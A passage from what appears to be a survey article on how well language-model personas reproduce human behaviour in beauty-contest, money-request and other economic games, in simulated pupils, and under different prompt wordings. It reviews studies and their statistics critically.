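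Aher and colleagues suspect that the cause is the later training that makes models truthful and helpful. Successive OpenAI models fit that explanation, since they presumably had more of this training, but they also differed in other ways that OpenAI had not published.

A story that GPT-4 wrote for Aher and colleagues has the same problem, though its style is childlike. Five-year-old Alice wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon, 238,900 miles away. She counts on her fingers and toes and correctly calculates that the drive would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days, at 60 miles an hour.

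### Simulated pupils in 2026

Recent research on limited characters comes mostly from education, where simulated pupils let trainee teachers practise. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of having a capable model play a less capable pupil. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so the designer has to specify what the pupil knows. A valid simulated pupil should apply an assigned misconception wherever it is relevant, and its mistakes should follow from the stated gaps and stay consistent over a conversation. Outside those gaps, it should perform at its supposed level, without expert shortcuts or random errors. By this standard, the persona "seven-year-old" specifies very little, since it doesn't establish whether the child can take two thirds of a number.

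Models can depart from even detailed persona profiles. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils whose profiles listed their knowledge and misconceptions. The study included only conversations with at least one departure from the profile, so it shows what kinds of failure occur but not how common failure is overall. Knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had accounted for 66.9% of departures in a subtraction lesson, 55.4% in a science lesson and 36.5% in an addition lesson.

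Xu and colleagues then recreated situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had been too competent for its profile, and ran each three times. The next table gives the percentage of that model's new replies that again broke the profile.

| What the model received | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's last question alone | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| The earlier conversation in the system prompt | 90.0 | 47.1 |
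| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| A similar conversation with the model's own new replies | 70.0 | 33.3 |

These percentages could come from as few as 20 situations in subtraction and 17 in science, so small differences mean little. The rise from a single question to a full conversation is larger and appears in both lessons. A teacher's follow-up questions encourage the pupil to answer correctly, which may pull the model away from its misconception. If the same happens in games, an agent could pass a short test of its role and still play too well after several rounds of feedback.

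More capable models generally broke the profile less often. However, the researchers chose the situations because GPT-5.3-chat had failed in them, so the comparison with the other three models is biased against it. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) compared simulated classes with real results from a US national mathematics test and found that models weaker at mathematics often simulated struggling students better. Both findings can hold because a strong model may follow a written profile more carefully, while a weak one gets hard questions wrong without being told to.

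Designers can also supply the mistakes a persona should make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of programming errors without guidance, but a realistic one when told which errors were common and how often they occurred. *PS²* (2026) instead trains a model on deliberately flawed solutions so that it performs poorly by default. Either approach can make the errors more lifelike, but for a strategic game the designer would also need to specify how the character thinks about other players.

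### Longer reasoning and weaker roles

Models trained to reason at length do not seem to be reliably better at playing personas less capable than themselves. Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the same situations with reasoning effort set to none and to high. With high effort, it broke the pupil's profile slightly less often when it received a single question, but more often in all three versions with a conversation. Errors in the judging could hide or create a small difference, since people accepted only 81% of the roughly 200 verdicts they checked, even though at least three of the four model judges had agreed on each.

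Earlier studies had similar results but mostly measured how well a model portrays a character, not how much the character knows. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) tested 17 models and found that step-by-step reasoning tended to lower scores on four role-play benchmarks and raise them on two. Its analysis of Qwen2.5-7B suggested that reasoning takes attention away from the role and makes the character's speech more formal, much like the seven-year-old's headed steps. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) compared seven models playing villains with and without explicit reasoning, and found that reasoning brought no general improvement.

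*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) asked models to solve mathematics problems as high or low performers. Accuracy fell in the low-performing role, but the size of the drop varied widely. Asking OpenAI's o1 to revise its answers did little or nothing to improve how it played the low-performing role. Including a worked example made most models more accurate in that role, even though they had been told to do badly.

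### Knowing less or using less

Maia-2, a chess model rather than a general language model, gives a clearer view of what happens inside a network that plays below its best. Its developers trained it to predict the moves of human players at a chosen rating, including their mistakes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at the highest. The paper examines whether the model has less information about good moves at the lowest setting or uses less of the information it has.

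The researchers trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activity. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. They then retrained only the final layer, which turns that activity into a move. On new positions, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

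The new layer was trained on correct moves, so it may have added some skill. But most of the gain remained when Jiao and colleagues trained it only on the model's activity at the highest rating, which suggests that the activity at low ratings contains much the same information. So at low ratings, Maia-2 seems to detect the threat but not act on it. A network can evidently play badly without losing its knowledge. However, Maia-2 was trained extensively on human mistakes, whereas a language model usually gets only a short description of a child.

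### How to separate the explanations

Three main explanations could account for a model reasoning too well when it plays a child. The model may be unable to keep its own knowledge out of its answers. It may be imitating a stereotype of children that includes baby talk and round numbers but no specific weaknesses in reasoning. Or the instruction to think step by step may bring out ability that the persona would otherwise have masked.

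None of these explanations fits all the evidence. Models can hold back at least sometimes, since the young characters in the bandit game did earn less. Written reasoning cannot fully explain why models outperform their personas, because the simulated adults gave perfect answers even though the prompt asked only for a number. Reasoning can even help a model play a less capable character if it is about that character, as when GPT-4 explained child development before playing the child. The agent playing the seven-year-old instead reasoned mainly about how to win.

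A modified guessing game could test the three explanations together. Each agent would play in a large group and be told that the other players will average 50, so it need not guess their beliefs. The profile would describe a child who thinks that "two thirds" means "half" and who should therefore name 25 instead of the correct answer, 33. Because this mistake lowers the answer, an agent that merely imitates a weak player by choosing a high or round number would be easy to spot. Each agent would play once writing out its steps and once giving only a number.

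| Number only | With written steps | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | The model can follow the child's misconception |
| 33 | 33 | It cannot hold back the correct method |
| 25 | 33 | Writing out the steps brings back the correct method |
| 40 or 50 | 40 or 50 | It is playing a general idea of a child |

The same model would first have to answer 33 in both formats without a persona. Otherwise, a wrong number might reflect the model's own limits, as it could for many of the 2024 models that answered about 50 when they had no room to calculate.

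The agent's strategy needs a separate test. If the profile describes a child who ignores the other players and always picks a favourite number, the agent should name that number whether the others will average 20 or 60. If its answer rises with their average, it is still working out a best response, even if it sounds like a child.

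## Do persona effects match differences between real people?

An agent that names a lower number in the guessing game as a professor than as an artist is realistic only if real professors and artists differ in the same direction and by a similar amount. A simulation can also match people in one respect and fail in another. Suppose four people name 0, 20, 40 and 60, and a researcher builds one agent for each of them. If all four agents name 30, they match only the average. If they name 60, 40, 20 and 0, in that order, they match the whole distribution, but every agent is wrong about its own person. Their average error is 40 points, compared with 20 for the agents that all named 30. Agents with a realistic spread of choices can therefore predict individuals worse than agents with no spread.

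### How guesses differ between groups of people

To estimate how many steps people think ahead, Camerer and colleagues compiled first guesses from many groups that had played with a fraction of about 2/3. Here are some of them, rounded.

| Group | Average guess | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 38 | 19 |
| Students in Germany | 37 | 20 |
| People aged about 70 and over | 37 | 18 |
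| US high-school students | 33 | 19 |
| Economics PhDs | 27 | 19 |
| Portfolio managers | 24 | 16 |
| Game theorists | 19 | 22 |

The game theorists guessed half as high as the chief executives, a gap of 1.7 steps on the ladder. Much of that gap presumably comes from knowing the game. The executives guessed about the same as ordinary students, so a demanding career does not by itself lead to low guesses. Age also doesn't seem to matter much among adults. The economics PhDs guessed about half a step lower than the high-school students, but there were only 16 of them, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

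Newspaper contests give much larger samples. Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues (2002), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity, ...*, analysed contests with almost 8,000 entries in all. Readers of the *Financial Times* averaged about 19, readers of the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* 22, and readers of the Spanish business paper *Expansión* 25. These readers chose to enter and had days to think, so the low averages may be weak evidence about the effect of occupation.

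Most of these groups also played against people like themselves. A game theorist playing other game theorists has reason to guess low both because of their own training and because their opponents share it. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) changed only the opponents, and undergraduates guessed lower numbers against graduate students than against other undergraduates. An agent given a game theorist's profile but no information about its opponents is therefore not in the same position as the people whose guesses averaged 19.

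Among children, age makes a large difference. In *The evolution of choice and learning in the two-person beauty contest game*, Brocas and Carrillo (2020) used a picture version of the two-player game. The share of children who found the equilibrium on their first try rose from about 18% at age five to about 61% at age ten, then levelled off. Cognitive ability matters among adults too. In *Higher cognitive ability is associated with lower entries in a p-beauty contest*, Burnham, Cesarini and colleagues (2009) tested more than 600 Swedish twins and found that those with higher cognitive ability tended to choose lower numbers.

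The human gap between high school and a doctorate is about as large in points as the education gaps among Pan and colleagues' agents, but the agents' guesses vary much less within groups. If Qwen2-72B agents varied about as much with profiles as without, their largest education gap was one standard deviation, compared with about 0.3 for people. If guesses followed a bell curve, a random member of the more educated group would guess lower than a random member of the other group 76% of the time among agents and 58% among people. The simulation got the direction of the education effect right but greatly overstated how well education predicts a person's play.

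### Simulated students and professionals

The student and professor agents of Trencsenyi and colleagues can be compared directly with real people, because the original two-player experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel had 132 first-year students and 130 professionals. The students averaged 35.6. The study reports an average of 27.7 for the professionals, but this is probably an error. A later study by the same team gives a combined average of 29.05, which implies about 22 for the professionals, and its significance test also fits a gap of about 13 or 14 points between the groups.

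With both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the profiles reproduced the direction of the human difference between students and professionals, but the gap of about 3.6 points was a little over a quarter of the human one. Haiku's average for professionals, 25.2, was fairly close to the human average, but its average for students was almost seven points too low. GPT-4o's averages were far too low for both roles.

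The later study, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), tested whether more elaborate agents behave more like people, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each agent had no profile, a short role as a novice or expert, or a full biography. Some agents chose a number in one step, while others first predicted the opponent's guess. In half of the set-ups, the agent also had to answer three questions: what kind of situation it was in, what kind of person it was, and what such a person should do.

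The most elaborate version of Haiku came within 0.02 steps of the average human reasoning level, but it matched the distribution of human guesses less closely. Trencsenyi and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance guesses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The elaborate version was 16.1 points from the human distribution. The closest match, at 14.3 points, came from Haiku agents that predicted the opponent's guess but had no profile and no extra questions. Across all the set-ups, richer profiles brought the average reasoning level significantly closer to the human one but had no significant effect on the distance between the distributions.

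Human guesses in this game vary almost as much as numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100 (standard deviation 28.3), and 23% of people named 0. Haiku agents named 0 in only one set-up. Of 100 Sonnet agents that answered in one step without a profile, 2 named 0. When they also had to answer the three questions, 52 named 0, but adding a profile reduced that to 10 or 11. Expert agents named 0 more often than student agents, as human experts do compared with students, but zeros were rare in both roles.

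Errors also seemed more even across the two groups when the agents first predicted the opponent's guess, differing by no more than 0.4 of a level between students and experts. This small difference doesn't show that the simulation was accurate, because one that misjudged both groups by two whole levels would have a difference of zero.

Trencsenyi and colleagues then moved the permitted range to between 100 and 200, subtracted 100 from the agents' answers, and checked whether they matched the original ones. They treated large differences as a failure to generalise, but the shift changes how the game works, so an agent that reasoned equally well in both games could give quite different answers. A player who expects the opponent to name 150 and takes two thirds of it arrives at 100, which becomes 0 after the subtraction. In the original game, the same reasoning starts from 50 and leads to 33.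 Some agents also named numbers outside the permitted range, which is better evidence of a problem, and Sonnet did so more often than the smaller Haiku.

### The 11–20 money request game

Because models often recognise the guessing game, researchers have looked for a less famous test of reasoning depth. In the 11–20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 extra shekels. Requesting 20 is the obvious, safe choice and counts as level 0. The best reply to 20 is 19 (level 1), the best reply to 19 is 18 (level 2), and so on.

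In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 also receives the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the "costless" variant, every request below 20 guarantees 17 shekels, so asking for less than 19 costs no more than asking for 19. These are the percentages of students who made each choice.

| Request | Basic (108 people) | Cycle (72 people) | Costless (53 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
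| 19 | 12 | 47 | 40 |
| 18 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| 17 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 11 to 15 | 14 | 3 | 12 |

In the basic version, 17 was the most popular request and also earned the most on average. Because 30% of people asked for 18, a request for 17 earned an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels. A request for 19 earned an average of 19 + 20 × 0.06 = 20.2, because 6% asked for 20. Kader and Lee, who allowed for some players choosing at random, estimated the average human depth of reasoning in this game at 1.78 steps, with an interval of 0.81 to 3.00.

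Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had eight models play the basic game 1,000 times each between February and April 2024. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and most of the others nearly always chose 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's choices varied even more widely than people's, partly because it misunderstood the rules and treated 12, 15 or 16 as the highest amount that guaranteed a profit. In the cycle version, people moved strongly towards 19, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices. None of the models matched the human distribution.

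To test demographic personas, Gao and colleagues recruited 143 people in the United States and gave the models each person's gender, age, race, employment, marital status, income, education and religion. The models' requests did not become more varied or more like people's. Because these combinations of attributes came from real people, odd or stereotyped biographies can't explain the failure. Such facts give a model little basis for requesting 17 instead of 19.

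Only one method, fine-tuning GPT-4o on the choices and explanations that Arad and Rubinstein had published, produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from the human one. The researchers compared the model's choices with those of the same people whose data they had used for training. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show how the model would play a new game. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from many psychology experiments, gave varied answers but still did not match people.

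In the money request game, the advanced models reasoned about two levels less deeply than the typical student, but earlier studies had found them equal to people or better in the guessing game. Familiarity with the guessing game may explain the difference. When the researchers asked the models to recite each game's instructions, the models were right 75% to 100% of the time for the guessing game and almost never for the money request game.

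### Prompts that state a level of reasoning

A researcher can state directly how far ahead an agent should think, instead of giving only demographic details such as "45 years old, married, employed." For *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) wrote ten short prompts for GPT-4o, most of them based on the level-k model. One reads "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They calculated which mixture of the ten best reproduced the choices of the 108 students in the basic game. The mixture consisted mainly of that prompt (47%) and one for a thinker who varies between levels 0 and 5 (34%). Most of the remaining weight went to agents that picked low numbers at random or took the safest amount. The prompt "You are Homo Economicus" received no weight.

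Manning and Horton measured the fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and rises when a model assigns too little probability to choices that people made. They compared the mixture with GPT-4o without instructions, and with mixtures fitted in the same way from prompts not based on theory: historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types, and agents told to always pick a given number. The historical figures are the closest of these to an ordinary persona. In the mixture of historical figures, the procedure gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar and most of the rest to Confucius.

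| Prompts | Basic game | Costless version | Cycle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Levels of reasoning | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Historical figures | 2.16 | worse than no prompt | worse than no prompt |
| "You always pick" a number | 0 | worse than no prompt | worse than no prompt |

The bottom row shows why every claim that simulated agents match a human distribution calls for caution. A researcher can always get a perfect match by telling 6% of the agents to pick 20, 12% to pick 19, and so on, but these agents are useless when the rules change because they keep picking the same numbers. The agents with stated levels of reasoning adapted to both variants, although the researchers had fitted the mixture only to the basic game.

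Manning and Horton also tested the level-k agents on four new games, with ranges of 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, which they recruited 955 online participants to play. The agents' error was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without instructions. In the basic and cycle versions, the agents predicted the online participants' choices better than the original students' choices did. The online participants most often chose 8 in the basic version, which corresponds to 18 in the original and is one step shallower than the students' most common choice. Manning and Horton suggest that this is due to differences in the setting or in beliefs about other players. The smaller bonus may also have contributed, since it was 10 instead of 20 while each step down still cost 1.

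For a broader test, the researchers defined 883,320 games by varying the range, the bonus and the rules. They drew 1,500 at random and collected choices from 4,249 people, about three per game. On average, the level-k agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without instructions. The ratio was 1.48 against a cognitive hierarchy model with a mean of 1.5 steps and 1.38 against Nash equilibrium. These ratios rank the methods but do not show how accurate the best one is.

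Manning and Horton thus matched distributions in games they had not used for fitting, but they did not try to match individuals. Their prompts also don't link depth of reasoning to identities such as professor or retired teacher. Simulating teachers and professors this way would first require human data on how deeply each group reasons.

### Agents built from measured people

To test agents against individuals, researchers need both a description of each person and a record of that person's choices. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, used data on 522 Koreans in their thirties who had answered 65 questions about their background, education, attitudes and experience of the arts. Each person had also said whether they would attend a concert and an exhibition at the normal price, whether they would attend at a price of their own choosing, and how much they would then pay.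 The task has no opponent, so it tests whether a persona captures a person's choices, not their strategic reasoning.

GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B then answered as each of the 522 people. In every set-up, they got all of a person's answers right for fewer than 5% of people. That is a harsh standard, since it includes naming the exact amounts. The yes-or-no questions are a fairer test, but accuracy on them is less impressive than it looks because most people answered yes. The published percentages imply that 409 people would attend the concert at their own price and 327 would attend the exhibition. Someone who always answered yes would therefore be right 78% of the time for the concert and 63% for the exhibition.

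| Would attend at their own price | Concert | Exhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 78% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 79% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75% | 65% |

With 65 facts about each person, the models did hardly better than with no information, and GPT-4o did much worse for the concert. Accuracy often improved when the prompt included the person's real answers to the earlier questions, which amounts to giving the model some of that person's behaviour. Rewriting the 65 answers as a biography lowered accuracy. With the person's earlier answers included, GPT-4o got every answer right for 4.0% of people when given the survey answers and for 0.2% when given a biography.

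Choi and colleagues found better agreement at the group level. They estimated how each background variable related to people's choices and to the simulated choices. When the prompt included people's real earlier answers, the two relationships had the same direction for 72% to 86% of the variables, depending on the model. However, the models' prices clustered at a few amounts, while people's prices were widely spread.

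Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, described people by how they behave, using data on 1,000 people from an earlier survey. The survey, which had real money at stake, measured 21 tendencies such as altruism, trust, patience, risk aversion and willingness to punish. Each agent received one person's scores, age, gender, country and cognitive reflection test result. The agents played the ultimatum game with 100 coins, either proposing a division or deciding whether to accept one. The next table gives the distance between the agents' choices and people's, where lower is better.

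| Model | Proposer, no profile | Proposer, 21 traits | Responder, no profile | Responder, 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.25 | 1.09 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The responders improved much more than the proposers, at least for GPT-4o and Claude. A responder only has to judge the offer, and traits such as a dislike of having less than others apply almost directly to that judgment. A proposer has to anticipate what the responder will accept, which is the strategic part of the game, and scores for altruism and patience help little with that.

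The comparison also makes the profiles look a little more effective than they are. Because the temperature was zero, the 1,000 proposers without profiles were nearly identical, and almost any varied text would have spread their offers. Kitadai and colleagues did not test agents with demographic facts alone, so it is unclear how much the behavioural scores added. The trait scores and the human game results also came from different people, so the study could compare distributions but not individuals.

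Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested demographics alone in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The same people filled in surveys and made choices for real money in the dictator game, both roles of the trust game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma. They repeated all of this two weeks later, which shows how well people's first responses predict their second.

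Richer data raised accuracy on survey questions about politics, religion and similar topics from 60.4% with demographic facts to 72.8% with the interview and survey answers combined. People matched their own answers 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. In the games, richer data did not improve accuracy. The errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prediction of a person's choices in the games | Average error |
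|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Agent with survey and interview | 0.29 |
| Agent with interview | 0.28 |
| The average choice of all participants | 0.28 |
| Agent with demographic facts | 0.27 |
| The same person two weeks later | 0.21 |

Agents given a two-hour interview about someone's life predicted that person's choices no better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice. People's own earlier choices were a clearly better guide, so the differences between people were partly predictable. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call hyper-rationality, the agents' tendency to stay closer than people did to the choice that earns the most money. Interviews did not reduce it, perhaps because people describe their values in an interview but not how they would weigh them against money.

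Training a smaller open model on other participants' choices lowered the error for individuals to 0.24, but that model gave nearly everyone the same answer. It therefore represented the population less accurately, as in the example of the four agents that all name 30. These five games depend more on generosity and trust than on depth of reasoning, so results might differ in a guessing game with the same 1,052 people.

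### Behavioural profiles for unfamiliar games

The latest attempt, *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), chooses what to put in a profile by testing it. The study used public goods games, three-player bargaining, and the variants of the money request game that Manning and Horton created. A language model read the records of past participants and scored them from 0 to 10 on features taken from the research literature, but only where the record contained direct evidence. GPT-5 mini then used these profiles to play the part of new participants in games with different rules.

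The researchers tried each feature alone, kept the one that helped most in the earlier games, and added others as long as the simulation improved. The best feature was how sharply a person stops contributing after others behave badly in public goods games, a preference for trading large packages in bargaining, and sensitivity to payoffs in the money request games. The scores below are for new games with new people. A score of 0 is the result of an uninformed guess, and 100 is the match expected from another group of people.

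| Profile | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Best two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| All features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |

The general-purpose personas came from three existing collections. One of these, a set of demographic backstories based on a US election survey, scored −8.7 in the public goods games. A single well-chosen fact about behaviour worked better than any of the collections, and adding more facts brought no clear benefit. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the behavioural profiles included the evidence for each score, such as an earlier participant's choice in a related game, and the personas did not. Some of the advantage may therefore come from showing the model how people play, regardless of the feature's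 label.

The money request results are also limited because Na and colleagues pooled all the games that shared a bonus rule before comparing distributions. The pooled distributions can match perfectly even if people ask for high amounts in one game and low amounts in another while the simulation does the reverse. When the researchers compared choices game by game, agents without a profile did better than those with one. Manning and Horton's level-k agents, by contrast, beat a model without instructions when scored on each game separately, but the two studies used different models and measures.

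The least useful feature during selection was how a person deals with uncertainty about the other player's reasoning, which is central to this game in level-k theory. This may be because almost every participant had made only one choice, which rarely reveals a belief. For instance, someone who picked 6 from a range of 1 to 6 had clearly taken the highest guaranteed payoff. That person's profile had a score of 9 out of 10 for payoff sensitivity but none for depth of reasoning, because several levels would have led to the same number.

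The profiles also worked best in the type of game they came from. Public goods and bargaining profiles improved the simulation of money requests, but a money request profile lowered the score in public goods games from −1.0 to −68.0. The selected features changed when the researchers used other models to write the profiles or play the games, so a feature that helps one model simulate people is not necessarily a stable trait of those people. The profiles described different people from those in the new games, so the study could match populations but not individuals.

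## How far persona results depend on wording and design

A persona prompt is a reliable instrument only if its result holds across models, repeated runs and rewordings that keep the same meaning. A reliable result can still be wrong, as with a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. But we can learn little about a persona from a result that depends on the prompt's phrasing.

When a prompt is reworded, it matters more that the gap between personas stays stable than that the numbers themselves do. Suppose an agent in the guessing game names 30 as an artist and 25 as an economist. If a reworded prompt gives 36 and 31, both numbers rise by six points but the gap is still five. If it gives 28 and 30, neither number moves by more than five points, but the artist now has the lower number and so looks like the deeper thinker. Few experiments with games check for this, although Manoranjan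 and Gaikwad found that outcomes in their environmental game varied across seven wordings of the roles.

### Nine ways to state one identity

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected the persona prompts of 47 earlier papers and found that they differed in two main ways. A prompt can assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask the model to think of such a person, or present a short interview in which the person states her gender and race. It can also convey the identity through a plain description, labelled categories, or a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations on five open models, with 15 groups defined by gender and by race or ethnicity. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, and for eight of the groups they also answered survey questions.

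The prompt format sometimes changed the output greatly. When prompts used the form "Think of a Hispanic woman", OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English. When prompts presented the same facts as an interview, it wrote nearly all of these self-descriptions in English.

Lutz and colleagues also counted words that appeared much more often for one group than for white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas, and measured how unevenly these words were spread across groups. The prompt's format affected this measure far more than its wording did. Using names instead of descriptions lowered it by 3.2 to 11.4, depending on the model, and the interview format lowered it by 2.6 to 10.0. A second phrasing within the same format changed it by at most 1.0, which was not statistically significant.

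In the survey, the choice of model mattered more than the prompt format. For OLMo 2 7B, the best model, the average distance from real people's answers was 0.14 in seven formats and 0.12 in the other two, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The two better formats were both interviews, and using names did not improve the results. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which are much larger, did worse than random answers. Llama put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer in 88% of cases, whereas members of real groups nearly always disagree.

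None of these tasks has an opponent, but the results matter for games because the prompt format alone can widen or narrow the difference an experimenter measures between female and male personas. Lutz and colleagues could treat smaller differences as an improvement, because people's self-descriptions should not revolve around race or gender. In a guessing game, nobody knows in advance how large the difference should be, so experimenters have no similar reason to prefer one format.

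### Paraphrases and larger changes of design

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, compared paraphrases with larger changes to the prompt. They rebuilt 12 classic experiments and ran them with ten models and four agent designs. The first design had no persona. The second added an instruction to act as a human participant, the third added facts such as age and occupation, and the fourth added a backstory written by Gemini 3. They scored the simulations by the estimated probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion.

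The researchers also tried three wordings of the demographic prompt on two models in two of the experiments, with openings such as "You are participating" and "Imagine you are a person". One experiment was on anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on people's estimates, and the other was on students' attitudes to drinking. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest scores, in percentage points.

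| Model | Experiment | Across three wordings | Across four designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | Drinking | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Drinking | 13.3 | 24.4 |

Paraphrasing mattered less than the design in all four cases. Part of that difference is expected, because the range of four scores tends to be about a fifth wider than the range of three, even if the scores differ only by chance. The smaller paraphrase effects, 1.3 and 2.4 points, may also be due to chance. The published standard errors imply that a score for one experiment is typically uncertain by about 4.5 points for these models, so repeated runs of one prompt might produce differences that large. The 13.3-point effect is harder to explain by chance. By comparison, adding demographic facts to the instruction to act as a participant raised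 scores by 3.4 points on average across all models and experiments, and the uncertainty interval for that gain includes zero. A researcher who tested demographic facts with a single wording could easily have found that they lowered scores.

Neither experiment in the paraphrase test is strategic, but four of the full set of 12 are economic games: Nagel's guessing game, a prisoner's dilemma, a bargaining game and the trust game. Judging by average scores on those four, the designs worked unpredictably.

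| Model | No persona | Human participant | With demographics | With backstory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The backstories more than halved the score for Gemini and Gemma but hardly affected GPT-5 Nano or Qwen. GPT-5 Nano lost 23 points when told only to act as a human participant, and regained them when the prompt added a few demographic facts, even though those facts seem to have little to do with bargaining. A more detailed persona is evidently not a safer choice, and a design that works well for one model may sharply lower the score of another.

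### Prompts that describe nobody

Text that describes no person can also change a model's choices. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, had eight models play the dictator game without personas under eight system prompts. Some prompts were empty or very short, and four were the long system prompts of commercial assistants. The researchers wrote the game instructions in ten neutral ways and ran each version ten times.

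Most models usually split the money equally, while people give away about 28% on average. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" mostly had little effect. The DeepSeek assistant's long system prompt made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but Claude's long system prompt did not, so length alone can't explain the shift. Gemini also gave away far more when the currency was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin".

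Einwiller and colleagues pooled the ten wordings with the ten repeats, so their results do not show how much of the variation came from each. Each model also converted its own written answers into amounts, and mistakes in that step could look like changes in generosity. A persona experiment may also give different results in a company's chat product than on the bare model, because the product adds a long system prompt.

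### The slant of generated profiles

When a language model writes the profiles, it can introduce a bias before any game begins. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured this by letting models write more and more of each profile. They started from census data on age, sex, race and state. In one version, a model added facts from fixed lists, such as education and type of occupation. In another, it also added political views and leisure interests, and in the freest version it wrote a whole description from the census data. Six open models produced about a million profiles.

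Li and colleagues used the profiles to simulate US presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and cast the votes, profiles with only census facts came closest to the real results. The more of a profile the model wrote, the further left the votes moved, until every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. The votes also moved left for 2016 and 2020, although those results were presumably in the training data. The same shift appeared when one model wrote the profiles and another voted, and instructions to be neutral made no substantial difference. One exception was Yi-34B, which leaned strongly to the right.

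A likely reason is that the profiles became more cheerful as the models wrote more of each one, with frequent words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and hardly any mention of hardship. The freest descriptions were presumably also the longest, so this experiment can't fully separate the effect of tone from that of length.

GPT-4o wrote the biographies in the AgentScope experiments, and nobody seems to have checked whether such a slant affects strategic play. It plausibly could, because a proud and community-minded character has a reason to trust a partner in a stag hunt, whatever the character's occupation. If the model describes teachers as warmer than traders, an experimenter may attribute a difference in play to occupation when it actually comes from the personality descriptions.

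### When persona attributes help

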